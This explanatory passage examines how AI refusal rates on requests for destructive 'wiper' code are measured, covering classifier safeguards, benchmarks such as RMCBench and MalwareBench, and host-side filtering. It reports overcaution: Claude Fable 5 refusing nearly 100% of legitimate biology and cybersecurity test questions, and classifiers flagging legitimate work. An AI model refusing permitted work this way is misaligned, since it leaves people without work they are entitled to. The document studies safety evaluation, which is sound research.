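OpenAI runs its main safety and jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product. This is the right way to find out whether the model has learned to refuse, but customers use the model with the classifiers on. The product is safer than the tests suggest when a classifier would block a harmful request, though it may be more annoying for people with legitimate ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake, so customers could see more refusals even though the model itself had become less likely to refuse legitimate requests.

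Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes. Its classifiers block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the independent company Vals AI. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that counted every refusal as a failure and one that included the answers of the older model that takes over when Fable 5's safeguards are triggered. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the older model took over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Vals AI's questions came from tests of ability, so the refusal rate of nearly 100% mostly shows how much legitimate work the safeguards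 stopped, rather than how well they protect against wipers.

Companies that didn't build a model can also add safeguards to it. When Young and Moody used an open-weight OpenAI model as one of their judges, 123 of the 6,675 requests were blocked, including 22% of those from one collection. They concluded that the service hosting the model had filtered the requests before they reached it. In a refusal test, anyone who missed this would have wrongly counted the 123 blocked requests as refusals by the model.

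### Looking for a rate on destructive code

RMCBench sorts its requests into eleven types, including viruses, ransomware, spyware and phishing, but has no category for wipers. Some requests for destructive code may be included under viruses or "others". Refusal rates varied by type, and phishing had the lowest at 13.99%, so the overall rate of 28.71% doesn't reliably indicate the rate for any one type.

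MalwareBench comes closer, because "system destruction" is one of its six main categories. The review gives no refusal rate for that category, and it can't be calculated from the overall rate of 60.93%. If a sixth of the requests had concerned destruction, the models could have reached the same overall rate by refusing all of these and about 53% of the rest, or none of these and about 73% of the rest. OpenAI's 91.5% has the same limitation, since it covers cybersecurity as a whole.

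In general tests, models refuse blunt requests more often than adversarial ones, and the newest models resist adversarial requests much better than those of mid-2026. A current model will therefore probably refuse an angry person who asks for a wiper and says why. The outcome is much less clear when someone asks for a program that permanently deletes files and gives no reason, because a technician retiring old computers could make the same request.

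Researchers could measure this with fairly little work. They could pair MalwareBench's requests for system destruction with legitimate requests for erasure software, have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, and run the test with and without the product's safeguards. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused to write any code that deletes data would get the best score.
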